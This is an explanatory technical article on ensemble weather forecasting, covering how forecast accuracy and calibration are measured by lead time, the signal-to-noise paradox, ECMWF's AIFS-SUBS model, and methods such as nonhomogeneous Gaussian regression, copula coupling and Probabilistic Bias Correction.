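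In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. It kept its lead in the 2025 season, and over the three years its three-day errors were roughly 100 km in position and 11 knots in wind speed. It also predicted that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and strike Jamaica, which helped the US National Hurricane Center warn people early.

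These gains come from the model. The forecasts of Melissa had 50 members, and by the 1/*M* law, going from 50 to 1,000 reduces the RMSE of the mean by only 0.9%, or about 1 km for an error of 100 km. Rapid strengthening depends on processes near the storm's centre that coarse global models usually represent poorly. If a model cannot produce a storm that strengthens this way, running 1,000 members won't produce one either.

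The extra members make the probability estimates more precise. If the model gives a town a 2% chance of hurricane-force winds, there is a 36% chance that none of 50 members will include them. With a thousand members, at least one almost certainly will, and the standard error of the estimated 2% is 0.4 percentage points. Forecasters can then draw a detailed map of the risk along a coast, where neighbouring towns may differ by only a few points.

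That precision concerns the model's own probability, which may be wrong. The related model WeatherNext 3 has too little spread in the strength of tropical cyclones. Suppose a storm's strength follows a bell curve but the ensemble has only 80% of the correct spread. The ensemble then gives a probability of 0.18% to exceeding a strength that storms really exceed 1% of the time. With 50 members, the forecaster would probably see no such storm and might suspect the ensemble was too small. With 1,000 members, they would see about two and could mistake 0.2% for a reliable estimate.

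## Measuring accuracy and calibration by lead time

At a long lead time, an ensemble can be much better than a single run but no better than climatology. Forecasters therefore need to measure separately, at each lead time, how much the ensemble mean reduces error compared with a single run, how much the ensemble improves the probabilities, and how much skill it has beyond climatology. The first two gains grow with lead time, and the third falls to zero.

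### The gain over a single run

The strongest single-run baseline for the ensemble mean is the *control run*, which starts from the best estimate of present conditions with no disturbance added. Other members start slightly away from that estimate, which puts them at a disadvantage from the first hour. In the shop's sales rule, a run without shocks would equal the mean. A weather model's control run differs from the mean because it keeps producing full-strength storms at every lead time, whether or not they are in the right place.

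Let *q* be the correlation between the control run and the outcome, both measured as departures from the climatological average, and set the climatological standard deviation to 1. The reasoning behind the √2 limit then gives the control run a mean squared error of 2(1 − *q*). In the simplest case, where everything follows bell curves, the mean of a large and reliable ensemble is *q* times the control run's departure from average. Its mean squared error is 1 − *q*², so

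$$\frac{\text{RMSE of the control run}}{\text{RMSE of the ensemble mean}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+q}}$$

The table follows the three gains as *q* falls with lead time.

| Correlation *q* | RMSE of control run | RMSE of ensemble mean | CRPS of ensemble, compared with control run | CRPS of ensemble, compared with climatology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 30% lower | 80% lower |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 31% lower | 56% lower |
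| 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 37% lower | 20% lower |
| 0.3 | 1.18 | 0.95 | 43% lower | 5% lower |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 50% lower | no difference |

In the first days, the control run is almost as accurate as the ensemble mean. Once *q* drops below 0.5, the control run is worse than climatology. When *q* reaches zero, the ensemble mean only reproduces climatology, and the control run's RMSE is 1.41 times that of the mean. An ordinary member has 1.41 times the RMSE of the ensemble mean at every lead time.

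In this simple case, a forecaster could get the same gains without an ensemble by multiplying the control run's departure by *q* and adding a bell curve based on past errors. An ensemble is more useful than this method only if it distinguishes uncertain days from safe ones, or predictable features of the weather from unpredictable ones.

ECMWF's scores show that its ensemble does the latter. They use the *anomaly correlation*, which measures how closely forecast departures from average match observed ones across a map. Multiplying a forecast by a constant cannot change this correlation, yet the ensemble mean scores better than the control run. According to ECMWF's user guide, the correlation falls to 0.6 at about day 8 or 9 for the control run and day 10 for the ensemble mean. Below that level, the forecast positions of weather systems have no value. Averaging smooths away small features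 whose positions differ between members and keeps the large ones they share. The gain over ordinary members is larger. From July 2023 to June 2024, the mean matched a member's day 7 score on day 9 for the pressure pattern about 5.5 km up, and on day 9½ for temperature at about 1.5 km.

Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, place single runs of two AI models, ECMWF's AIFS and Google DeepMind's GraphCast, between the control run and the ensemble mean on the same measure. Both models were trained to minimize squared error, which rewards blurring a feature whose position is uncertain, so part of their advantage over the control run probably comes from approximating an ensemble mean.

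That advantage does not last into the third week. *Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction* (2026) compares GraphCast and another AI model with ACCESS-S2, Australia's physics-based seasonal forecasting system, over 38 years of hindcasts. The AI models were slightly better in week 1, but the ACCESS-S2 ensemble mean was best in weeks 3 and 4. The AI models' training data covered many of those years, which, if anything, would have improved their scores. The comparison changes both the model and the number of runs, so it doesn't measure the effect of averaging alone.

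Skill beyond climatology can run out much sooner than these correlations suggest. For daily rain and snow outside the tropics, ECMWF's ensemble has a CRPS only about 10% better than climatology's by day 7.

### Rank histograms and spread

To make a *rank histogram*, the forecaster sorts the members for each past forecast and records where the outcome falls among them. If the outcome behaves like one more member, every position is equally likely and the histogram is flat. With a large ensemble, it is easier to divide the forecast distribution into ten parts of equal probability. The table gives the share of outcomes in some of those parts for bell-shaped forecasts.

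| Ensemble | Lowest tenth | Middle two tenths, average | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Spread 30% too small | 18% | 7% | 18% |
| Spread 30% too large | 5% | 13% | 5% |
| Always too low by half a standard deviation | 4% | 9% | 22% |
| Too high by one standard deviation in winter, too low by one in summer | 20% | 6% | 20% |

The histogram is U-shaped when the ensemble has too little spread, domed when it has too much, and sloped when it has a constant bias. In the last row, two opposite biases produce almost the same U shape as too little spread, even though the spread is correct and increasing it would be the wrong fix. Comparing spread with error is just as misleading, since the ratio is 0.71 in the last row and 0.70 in the second, where the ensemble is too narrow. Separate histograms for winter and summer would reveal the biases by sloping in opposite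 directions.

To compare spread with error, the forecaster multiplies the squared error of the ensemble mean by *M*/(*M* + 1), which corrects for ensemble size. Haiden and colleagues found that spread and error matched very well for ECMWF's pressure forecasts in the winter of 2024–25. For temperature at about 1.5 km, the ensemble was more underdispersed than in earlier years.

An ensemble's spread can match its error on average but still fail to distinguish safe days from risky ones. To test for this, forecasters group past forecasts by spread and calculate the error in each group. In a good ensemble, groups with twice the spread have twice the error. Haiden and colleagues found that in the world's main weather models, spread predicted differences in error only moderately well on day 1 but captured most of the variation by day 6, so calibration improved with lead time even as accuracy declined.

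Raising the spread can have side effects. An upgrade in November 2024 increased the spread of ECMWF's near-surface wind forecasts and improved their CRPS by 12% on day 1 in the northern winter. But some members then produced rather extreme scenarios, and ECMWF expected to reduce the spread again. Anyone who uses the members as separate scenarios should check individual members as well as average scores.

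### Coverage and reliability diagrams

*Coverage*, the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated range, can reveal faults that the average spread does not. Suppose the forecast error always has a standard deviation of 1, but the ensemble's spread is 0.3 on half the days and 1.38 on the others. The root-mean-square spread is 1, which matches the error, yet the 90% ranges contain only 68% of outcomes.

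Judging forecasts by coverage alone rewards vague ones, because a wide enough range contains any outcome. The *interval score*, or Winkler score, adds the width of the range to a penalty for each miss, and lower scores are better. For a 90% range, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. If the shop's range is 80 to 120 and sales are 125, the score is 40 + 20 × 5 = 140. A range of 60 to 140 would have scored 80 that month, but it would also score 80 in months when sales fall between 80 and 120, when the narrower range scores 40.

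For yes-or-no events, forecasters check calibration with a *reliability diagram*. They group forecasts by stated probability and plot how often the event happened in each group. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. A line flatter than the diagonal usually indicates overconfidence, since events given high probabilities happen less often than forecast, and events given low probabilities happen more often.

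Small ensembles flatten the line even if the model is perfect, as the week-four forecasts in the previous section illustrated. Spaeth and Roberts give a way to allow for this. The slope that a perfectly reliable ensemble would show is

$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } p(1-p)/(M-1)}{\text{variance of } p}$$

where *p* is the probability issued by an ensemble of *M* members. The forecaster can calculate it without any observations. For ten-member ECMWF forecasts of week-four temperature from 1,220 start dates, the observed slope was 0.128 for the middle third of the temperature range and 0.592 for the warmest third. Both look like serious failures next to a slope of 1, but the expected slopes were 0.128 and 0.586. The middle third does worse because its true probability seldom moves far from one third.

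The same flattening affects the comparison of spread and error across groups. After allowing for it, Spaeth and Roberts found that the slopes differed significantly from those of a reliable ensemble over only about 15% of the globe, compared with the 5% expected by chance alone.

### Coverage over 100 steps

In *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*, Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues (2026) measured how coverage changes over a long rollout. They trained neural networks to imitate simulations of a swirling fluid, rising smoke, a pattern-forming chemical reaction and a quantum fluid. Each network predicted rollouts of 100 steps, four steps at a time. The simulations contain essentially no randomness, so an ideal forecast would be a single path, and any spread in the ensemble has to represent what the network failed to learn.

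They compared two kinds of ensemble with about 80 million parameters and the same amount of training compute. One adds noise inside the network and trains on a version of the CRPS, as FGN does. The other uses flow matching, the method behind PathFM, on a compressed version of the data. The table shows how many outcomes fell inside the 90% ranges.

| Test | CRPS-trained ensemble | Flow matching on compressed data |
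|---|---|---|
| Swirling fluid, average over 100 steps | 87% | 65% |
| Chemical patterns, average over 100 steps | 43% | 34% |
| Rising smoke, first step | 73% | 60% |
| Rising smoke, step 100 | 37% | 19% |

Some of the shortfall comes from the size of the ensembles, which had ten members in these tests. By the 2/(*M* + 1) rule, even the full range of a perfect ten-member ensemble misses 18% of outcomes, and its 90% range is slightly narrower, covering only about 75%. Ensemble size can therefore explain the 73% coverage at the first step for rising smoke, but the decline to 37% is a sign of a fault, because the number of members stayed the same throughout.

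The two methods had broadly comparable errors over the rollouts, but their coverage differed greatly. Much of that difference came from compressing the data. Flow matching on the uncompressed data had about the same coverage as the CRPS-trained ensembles, but took far longer to run. In some training runs, coverage worsened while the CRPS on the validation data was still improving, so Greenbury and colleagues used the interval score to choose which version of each CRPS-trained network to keep.

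Wide ranges reveal such faults better than narrow ones. Coverage of the 10% ranges stayed within nine percentage points of the correct figure in every test. If a bell-shaped forecast has half the spread it needs, its 90% range contains 59% of outcomes, a gap of 31 points. Its 10% range contains 5%, a gap of five points.

### Scores for whole paths

All these checks test only the marginal distributions. The *energy score* extends the CRPS to whole paths. It replaces the difference between two numbers with the straight-line distance between two paths, calculated from all their steps together:

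$$\text{ES} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert x_i-y\rVert \;-\; \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert$$

Suppose the shop's sales are 10 above average in each of the next two months. One ensemble has the paths (10, 10) and (−10, −10), so good months go together. Another has (10, −10) and (−10, 10). Both ensembles have the values 10 and −10 in each month, so both have a CRPS of 5 for each month. The first ensemble's paths are at distances of 0 and 28.28 from the outcome, which average 14.14. Subtracting 7.07 for the distance between the two paths gives an energy score of 7.07. In the second ensemble, both paths are 20 from the outcome, and the same subtraction gives a score of 12.93.

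For steps *s* and *t*, the variogram score used in the copula tests is

$$\left(|y_s-y_t|^p - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}|x_{i,s}-x_{i,t}|^p\right)^2$$

added up over all pairs of steps, often with *p* = 0.5. Taking *p* = 1 for simplicity, the two months of actual sales differ by 0. The members' months differ by 0 in the first ensemble, which scores 0, and by 20 in the second, which scores 400.

A shift shared by all steps cancels out in the variogram score, so the first ensemble would still score 0 if sales had been 50 above average in both months. The energy score does detect such a shift but responds only weakly to errors in the dependence between steps. It also failed to distinguish the two methods that Greenbury and colleagues tested, even though their coverage was very different. Applying the ordinary checks to the quantity that matters, such as the quarter's total, is often more direct.

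### AIFS-SUBS

In December 2026, ECMWF began experimental daily use of AIFS-SUBS, its first AI model built for forecasts up to six weeks ahead. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) explains that this range is difficult because the starting state helps little after about two weeks, while the slow influence of the oceans and land is still weak. The remaining skill comes largely from a few large patterns. One is the Madden–Julian Oscillation (MJO), a region of tropical cloud and rain that moves slowly eastward around the globe. Another is a sudden stratospheric warming, in which the winds circling the pole high in the atmosphere break down, often bringing cold weather to northern Europe in the following weeks.

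Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*, use 24-hour steps instead of the 6-hour steps of ECMWF's medium-range AI model. ECMWF says this cuts the number of steps to week six from about 240 to about 40, although 42 days of 6-hour steps come to only 168. Each ensemble member gets new noise at every step, and training minimizes a nearly fair version of the CRPS. They trained the network first on single steps and then on three-step rollouts, and longer rollouts brought no further improvement. They also added data from the stratosphere and the heat radiated to space, which shows where the MJO's tall clouds are.

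AIFS-SUBS loses the day-night cycle. It also has no ocean or land model of its own, which limits it at the lead times when the ocean and land begin to matter.

Schloer and colleagues withheld 2007 to 2011 from training because a single test year would contain too few of the events that give the forecasts their skill. Meteorologists usually test such forecasts on about twenty years, but withholding more years would leave less data for training. The five years included a strong La Niña, an El Niño and several stratospheric warmings. Forecasting them is still easier than forecasting the real future, because the model trained on years before and after them and could learn the climate trend.

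Schloer and colleagues started ten-member forecasts on five dates in every month of those years, 300 dates in all, and did the same with ECMWF's physics-based model, the IFS. They compared the models using the fair CRPS. They scored weekly averages because daily fluctuations would hide the weak signal. They also measured each forecast relative to its own model's climatology, which removes constant biases, and scored those biases separately.

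| Lead time | AIFS-SUBS compared with the IFS, northern hemisphere | AIFS-SUBS compared with the IFS, tropics |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Slightly better at the surface, slightly worse in the stratosphere | Better at the surface and in the lower atmosphere |
| Week 2 | About equal | Better |
| Weeks 3 and 4 | About equal | About equal, better in the stratosphere |
| Weeks 5 and 6 | About equal | Worse for some temperatures and pressures, better in the stratosphere |

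AIFS-SUBS therefore roughly matches the physics-based IFS at long range but does not surpass it overall. Its biases are clearly smaller for most variables. One run also uses about 200 times less energy, partly because its grid is much coarser and it has 18 vertical levels instead of 137.

It is unclear how much of this comes from taking fewer steps. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) reports that the earlier medium-range model was already better than the IFS at two to three weeks and about equal later, but it was significantly worse in the stratosphere. The new model improves most clearly in the stratosphere and the tropics, where it also received new data.

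The correlation between forecast and observed MJO cloud patterns stayed above 0.5 for 33 days in AIFS-SUBS and for 25 days in the IFS. On the usual MJO index, which also includes winds, the two models' probabilistic skill did not differ significantly beyond day 12. Schloer and colleagues caution that five years contain few independent MJO events, so the eight-day gain may depend on the period.

Stratospheric warmings present the same difficulty, because the test period contained only four. In forecasts started on January 13, 2009, half of the AIFS-SUBS members predicted the breakdown of the polar winds later that month, and no IFS member did. To get a larger sample, Schloer and colleagues counted the warmings that occurred inside the simulated paths, whether or not they happened in reality. AIFS-SUBS produced 112 and the IFS 98, and about half in each model had a strong effect at the surface.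 This larger sample shows that the paths are realistic, but not that the model puts warmings on the right dates.

Real-time forecasts provide a cleaner but shorter test. Over 29 weeks of the AI Weather Quest, a forecasting competition, a sister version of the model scored about the same as the IFS. As a current example of skill at this range, the forecast that started on November 29, 2026 predicted that Christmas week would be about 1 °C warmer than normal across most of Europe, and ECMWF presents it as a shift in the odds.

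### The signal-to-noise paradox

The mean of a reliable ensemble should predict reality about as well as it predicts a member left out of the average. In some seasonal forecasts, the mean predicts reality better than it predicts the model's own members, which climate scientists call the *signal-to-noise paradox*. The best-known case is the North Atlantic Oscillation, the pressure difference that largely determines whether a European winter is mild and stormy or cold and calm. In 2014, the Met Office reported a correlation of 0.62 between its 24-member ensemble mean and the observed winter oscillation over 20 winters, far higher than the agreement among its members implied.

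Suppose a predictable signal correlates at 0.6 with reality but only 0.2 with each member. The mean of a very large ensemble isolates the signal, so it has the same two correlations. The *ratio of predictable components* (RPC) divides the first by the second and gives 3, where a reliable ensemble would give 1. Each member contains the right signal, but the signal is too weak relative to the unrelated noise. The table shows how the correlation between the ensemble mean and reality depends on the number of members.

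| Members | Signal of the right strength (0.6) | Signal too weak (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

With the weak signal, it takes about 13 times as many members to reach the same correlation. Doug Smith and colleagues estimated in 2020 that models forecasting the North Atlantic Oscillation several years ahead underestimate the predictable signal by a factor of ten and need about 100 times as many members as a perfect model would. Researchers often estimate the limits of predictability by testing how well a model predicts its own members. If the model's signal is too weak, as in the paradox, that test makes the real climate look less predictable than it is.

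Researchers have proposed several physical explanations. Models may respond too weakly to ocean temperatures or to the stratosphere. Passing storms may reinforce the jet stream too weakly in the models, possibly because the grids are too coarse. Or the models may switch too readily between weather patterns that persist longer in reality.

Others doubt that the evidence is strong enough to need a physical explanation. A correlation of 0.62 from 20 winters has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.24 to 0.83, and a weak signal would give a correlation close to the lower end. Antje Weisheimer and colleagues at ECMWF found in 2019 that the apparent paradox varied between periods in 110 years of hindcasts. They also found that spread matched error well, which seemed to contradict the claim that the ensemble was underconfident.

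But the two findings are compatible. In the example above, with a total variance of 1, the members have a standard deviation of 0.98 around the mean. The error of the mean has a variance of (0.6 − 0.2)² + (1 − 0.6²) = 0.80, or a standard deviation of 0.89. An RPC of 3 therefore corresponds to only 10% too much spread, too little to detect in a few dozen winters.

The dispute has since extended to forecasts a few weeks ahead. *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts* (2024) criticizes an earlier report of the paradox at this range for using fairly small ensembles and giving no uncertainty estimates. The paper treats the RPC as one of several measures of reliability, to be judged along with its sampling error. That seems right, because the RPC divides by a small and poorly known number. A physical cause remains plausible for winter and longer forecasts,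 but the size of the effect is much less certain than a single RPC value suggests.

### Too few independent cases

A weather service that issues a forecast every day has 365 forecasts to score after a year, but far fewer independent tests. Forecasts of week four that start one day apart share six of their seven target days. If the scores of *N* successive forecasts have a correlation of ρ from one to the next, and this correlation fades steadily with the gap, their average is about as precise as the average of

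$$N \times \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent scores. With ρ = 0.95, a year of daily forecasts is worth about nine.

Nine or ten cases can reveal only large calibration errors. Suppose a forecaster rejects a model if its 90% ranges contain seven or fewer of ten outcomes. The forecaster then has a 7% chance of rejecting a perfectly calibrated model and a 38% chance of accepting one whose ranges cover only 70% of outcomes. It takes about 70 independent cases to distinguish 80% coverage from 90% with reasonable confidence.

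A large dataset can contain few independent cases. For rising smoke, Greenbury and colleagues had nearly 25 million values to compare (a 64 × 64 grid, three variables, 100 steps and 20 test rollouts), but they calculated their standard errors from 20 cases because the values within a rollout are related. Forecasters who resample their data to estimate uncertainty should likewise draw whole rollouts, or blocks of start dates long enough to be nearly independent.

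Hindcasts supply more cases, and weather services depend on them beyond the second week because scores from real-time forecasts are noisy. But hindcast scores can change for reasons unrelated to the model. ECMWF's week-three hindcasts improved markedly in 2020 and 2021, mainly because they started from better estimates of past weather. Hindcast scores also don't reflect improvements made only to the real-time system, such as the increase from 50 members to 100.

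A forecast can also seem to improve because the reference forecast it is compared with got worse. In recent winters, ECMWF's forecasts for weeks three and four gained a large lead over *persistence*, which assumes that the anomalies forecast for week two will continue. Haiden and colleagues attribute this partly to persistence performing poorly, apparently because the northern hemisphere had no long spells of stationary weather. Forecasters should therefore report the reference's score along with the improvement over it.

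Non-overlapping test forecasts become scarce when the horizon is long compared with the record. Fifty years of annual data allow 41 ten-year forecasts, one starting each year, but at most five that do not overlap. Fitting the model on the first thirty years leaves twenty for testing, enough for only two non-overlapping forecasts.

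## Correcting, weighting and selecting members

Forecasters can use hindcasts to find a model's usual errors, some of which are regular enough to remove from the next forecast. They can correct the ensemble by shifting and stretching it, give some members more weight than others, or drop members that look wrong. Correction often works well because biases recur. Weighting and selection are riskier because they make the forecast depend on fewer paths and often rely on a handful of past cases.

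### Bias at each lead time

The simplest correction subtracts the average error found in hindcasts. The forecaster has to calculate this average separately for each lead time, because a model that starts from real conditions drifts towards its own climate. For the shop whose true average has dropped to 90 while the model still uses 100, the forecast is 2 too high after one month, 4.9 after three, 7.4 after six and 9.3 after twelve. Subtracting the twelve-month average of these errors, 6.9, from every month would leave the first month about 5 too low and the last still 2.4 too high.

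A bias correction adds error because the forecaster estimates the bias from a limited number of cases. If forecast errors have a standard deviation of 10, the average error of 20 independent hindcasts has a standard error of 2.2. Subtracting that average from the forecast removes the square of the true bias from the mean squared error but adds 100/20 = 5. If the true bias is 2, the correction removes 4 and adds 5, which makes the forecast slightly worse.

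Weather services reduce this sampling error by pooling hindcasts from neighbouring dates. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) describes how ECMWF does this for weeks three and four. ECMWF collects 11-member hindcasts from nine start dates in each of the past 20 years, 1,980 values in all, and finds the boundaries that divide them into five equal groups. It then counts how many of the current forecast's members fall into each group. A member in the warmest fifth of the model's climate counts as a forecast for the warmest fifth of the real climate, even if the model always runs two degrees too cold.

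### Adjusting the spread

*Nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression* corrects the mean and the spread together. Stephen Jewson and colleagues introduced it in 2004 to value weather derivatives, contracts that pay out according to the weather. The corrected forecast is a bell curve with

$$\text{mean} = a + b\,\bar{x}, \qquad \text{variance} = c + d\,s^2$$

where x̄ is the ensemble mean and *s* the spread. The forecaster chooses the four constants that would have given the best CRPS, or the highest likelihood, on past forecasts at that lead time.

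Suppose the constants for temperature ten days ahead are *a* = 2, *b* = 0.8, *c* = 1.5 and *d* = 1.2, and today's ensemble has a mean of 14 °C and a spread of 2 °C. The corrected mean is 2 + 0.8 × 14 = 13.2 °C. The corrected variance is 1.5 + 1.2 × 4 = 6.3, so the standard deviation is 2.5 °C. If the spread were 1 °C, the standard deviation would be 1.6 °C. The method therefore keeps the difference between more and less predictable days but reduces it to the size that past errors support.

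At longer lead times, *b* and *d* shrink towards zero, while *a* and *c* approach the climatological mean and variance. When the ensemble has no skill left, the corrected forecast is the climatology. A corrected forecast with properly fitted constants therefore rarely does much worse than climatology, whereas an uncorrected ensemble can.

### Putting the paths back together

Regression at each lead time produces a separate bell curve for each step, with no paths linking the steps. *Ensemble copula coupling* restores the paths. At each step, the forecaster takes as many evenly spaced quantiles from the corrected curve as there were raw members, then assigns them to the members in the order of their raw values. The member that was highest in month one before the correction gets the highest corrected value for month one, and likewise for the other ranks and months.

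A two-month sales forecast has three members. The corrected curve has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 6 in month one, and a mean of 98 and a standard deviation of 9 in month two. With three members, the quantiles are the 25%, 50% and 75% points, which are 96, 100 and 104 in month one and 92, 98 and 104 in month two.

| Member | Raw values | Rank in each month | Corrected path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
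| A | 104, 94 | middle, lowest | 100, 92 | 192 |
| B | 98, 99 | lowest, middle | 96, 98 | 194 |
| C | 110, 112 | highest, highest | 104, 104 | 208 |

Pairing the same six numbers in the opposite order, highest with lowest, would give totals of 200, 198 and 196. The monthly figures would stay the same, but the uncertainty about the total would almost disappear.

The *Schaake shuffle* takes the order from past observations instead. Suppose sales in the same two months were 97 and 96 in one year, 105 and 103 in another, and 101 and 108 in a third. The first year ranks lowest in both months, the second ranks highest and then middle, and the third ranks middle and then highest. Arranging the corrected values in the same order gives the paths (96, 92), (104, 98) and (100, 104).

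Which order is better depends on whether the model or the record more accurately represents how values vary together. Copula coupling takes its order from the raw members, which contain information about today's weather. If they disagree about when a storm will arrive, each coupled path still has the storm on one day rather than two. But the method also copies the model's mistakes. *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* points out that it can only restore correlations already in the raw forecast, so it cannot repair errors caused by a coarse grid. The Schaake shuffle uses observed correlations, including those between two valleys that share a grid cell in the model, but its order does not depend on today's weather. The shuffle seems the safer choice at long lead times, when the members retain little information about today's weather.

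A neural network can also learn the dependence from observations. The flow-matching method in the same paper corrects temperature and wind gust forecasts at 122 stations in western Europe up to five days ahead. It uses the mean and spread of the raw ensemble but no template for the order, and it can generate any number of corrected forecasts. The paper reports that the method captured correlations between stations better than the copula methods did and also gave better forecasts at single stations.

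### Corrections that depend on ensemble size

Another way to keep the paths is to move the members themselves. A linear *member-by-member* correction replaces each value *x* with

$$\hat{x} = a + b\,\bar{x} + c\,(x-\bar{x})$$

Here *b* adjusts the ensemble mean and *c* stretches or shrinks the members' distances from it. Since *c* is positive, the members keep their order, so the paths don't need to be reassembled.

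The constants are difficult to fit. Hindcasts usually have about ten members and real-time forecasts 50 or 100, so forecasters prefer to fit corrections with the fair CRPS, which adjusts for ensemble size but requires independent members. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* shows that a correction of this kind violates that requirement, because every corrected member depends on x̄ and therefore on all the others. Spreading the members out around their shared mean then gives the forecast a better score than it should have.

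The paper works this out for an ensemble that is perfectly reliable and needs no correction. Its fair CRPS is 0.564.

| Members used for fitting | Spread divided by error after fitting on the fair CRPS | Fair CRPS after fitting | Variance of members divided by variance of outcomes, after fitting on the ordinary CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.45 | 0.446 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 0.556 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 1.04 | 0.564 | 0.98 |
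| 100 | 1.02 | 0.564 | 0.99 |

With three members, the score appears to improve by 21%, but the spread becomes more than twice as large as it should be. The ordinary CRPS keeps spread and error balanced but makes the members vary too little from one forecast to the next.

The constant *b* has a related problem. For both scores its best value in this example is

$$b = \frac{N\sigma^2}{N\sigma^2+\alpha^2}$$

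where *N* is the number of members, σ² the variance of the predictable signal and α² the variance of the members around it. Suppose the signal has a tenth of the noise variance, as it might in week four. The best *b* is then 0.5 for ten members and 0.91 for 100. A forecaster who fits it on ten-member hindcasts and applies it to a 100-member forecast throws away almost half of the signal.

The same fault appears in PoET, a neural network in which each member's correction depends on all the other members. It was trained on nine-member ECMWF hindcasts of weekly temperature from 1959 to 2017, and the spread of its corrected forecasts was about 20% larger than the error. In nine-member tests on later years, PoET seemed to improve weeks two to six significantly when measured relative to each forecast's own climatology, but it made 100-member forecasts worse. Training on three members was unstable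 and gave a spread 2.8 times the error.

A modified network avoids this by correcting each member separately, combining information across lead times instead of across members. Its results were nearly the same whether it trained on three or nine members and whether it corrected nine or 100. But nearly all of its benefit came from removing the average bias, and after allowing for that, its week-one forecasts were slightly worse than the raw ones. A forecaster who trains a correction on hindcasts with few members should test it on an ensemble as large as the real one before trusting the score.

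### Probabilistic Bias Correction

Guan and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft Research, correct forecasts for weeks three and four by adjusting the probabilities calculated from the members, without changing the members themselves. Their method, *Probabilistic Bias Correction* (PBC), divides temperature, rain or pressure at each place into five equally common ranges and calculates the share of members below each boundary. It then applies two simple corrections in parallel.

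Debias++ subtracts the average gap between forecast and outcome at the same time of year over the past 20 years. If past forecasts gave an average probability of 26% to a week in the coldest fifth, but such weeks occurred 20% of the time, Debias++ lowers an ensemble probability of 30% to 24%. It uses hindcasts within 14, 28 or 35 days of the date, whichever window gave the best scores over the previous three years.

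Persistence++ is a regression for each place and boundary. It predicts whether the outcome will lie below the boundary from five inputs: a constant, the frequency on that date over the past 20 years, what happened in the most recent fully observed week, what happened about one lead time before that, and the model's own probability. With made-up weights, a past frequency of 18%, a cold latest week and a milder one before it, the result might be

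0.02 + 0.3 × 0.18 + 0.08 × 1 + 0.03 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.27

The probability of being below a boundary can't fall as the boundary rises. If a correction gives 35% for one boundary and 33% for a higher one, PBC replaces both with 34%, which can never worsen the score. It then averages the two corrections, which gives 26% in this example. The calculation needs little enough computing to repeat every day with the latest data.

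Guan and colleagues score the result with the *ranked probability score*, which adds up the squared differences between forecast and outcome at the boundaries between ranges and is in effect a coarse CRPS. Climatology, which gives each range 20%, scores 0.8 on average. The *skill score* is the proportional improvement on climatology's score, so ECMWF's *Evaluation System* assigns 1 to a perfect forecast, 0 to one no better than climatology, and negative values to anything worse. A skill of 0.1 means an average score of 0.72. In the simple bell-curve case, that corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.4 between the forecast signal and the outcome.

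| Forecast that PBC corrected | Test years | Variable | Skill before | Improvement from PBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics-based model, after ECMWF's own correction | 2016–2024 | Temperature | 0.07 to 0.10 | 26% to 37% |
| | | Pressure | 0.06 to 0.11 | 16% to 32% |
| | | Rain and snow | near zero | consistently positive |
| PoET | 2024 | Temperature | 0.16 to 0.19 | 5% to 7% |
| | | Pressure | 0.08 to 0.10 | 15% to 23% |
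| | | Rain and snow | 0.03 to 0.04 | 68% to 98% |
| AIFS-SUBS | 2025 | Average of all three | 0.03 | about double |

The percentages are large because the starting skill is small. Doubling a skill of 0.03 gives 0.06, which is still close to climatology. But PBC improved on ECMWF's own correction at 98% of locations for rain and snow, and at 89% to 92% for temperature and pressure.

PBC does more than correct bias. Persistence++ adds information from recent weather and pulls uncertain forecasts towards climatology, and running more members of the original model would have done neither. Persistence++ alone was significantly better than ECMWF's correction for every variable and week except pressure in week four, while Debias++ brought smaller gains.

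Guan and colleagues also trained PBC on the most extreme 5% of weeks. For extreme heat, PBC raised the skill of ECMWF's corrected forecasts by 51%, from a base of 0.07. Over more than 2,400 floods since 2016, PBC improved the raw model's skill for extreme rain by 76% to 92%, whereas ECMWF's correction reduced it to almost zero. But the flood test favours any method that tends to forecast more rain, because it includes only weeks and regions in which a flood happened. The regions are 20 degrees across, so they also contain many dry places, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

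PBC outputs only a set of probabilities for each week and place, so it does not preserve the paths. A dam operator who needs the total inflow over both weeks would still have to link the weeks using an order taken from the members or from past years.

### The AI Weather Quest

Tests on past years leave some doubt because developers know roughly what happened in them. ECMWF's AI Weather Quest removes that doubt by collecting forecasts before the outcome. Each week, teams submit global forecasts of the probability that temperature, pressure and rainfall will fall in each of five ranges during days 19–25 and 26–32. ECMWF publishes the scores weekly and ranks the teams every 13 weeks. According to *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026), 42 teams, each with up to three models, took part in the first two 13-week periods, from September 2025 to February 2026.

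Guan and colleagues entered as MicroEnsemble. Their best model, MicroDuet, applies PBC to both ECMWF's model and PoET, then combines the results. For each variable, they considered only three options, either corrected model alone or an equal average of the two, and picked the one that did best on data from 2024. They used the average for temperature, ECMWF's model for rain and PoET for pressure.

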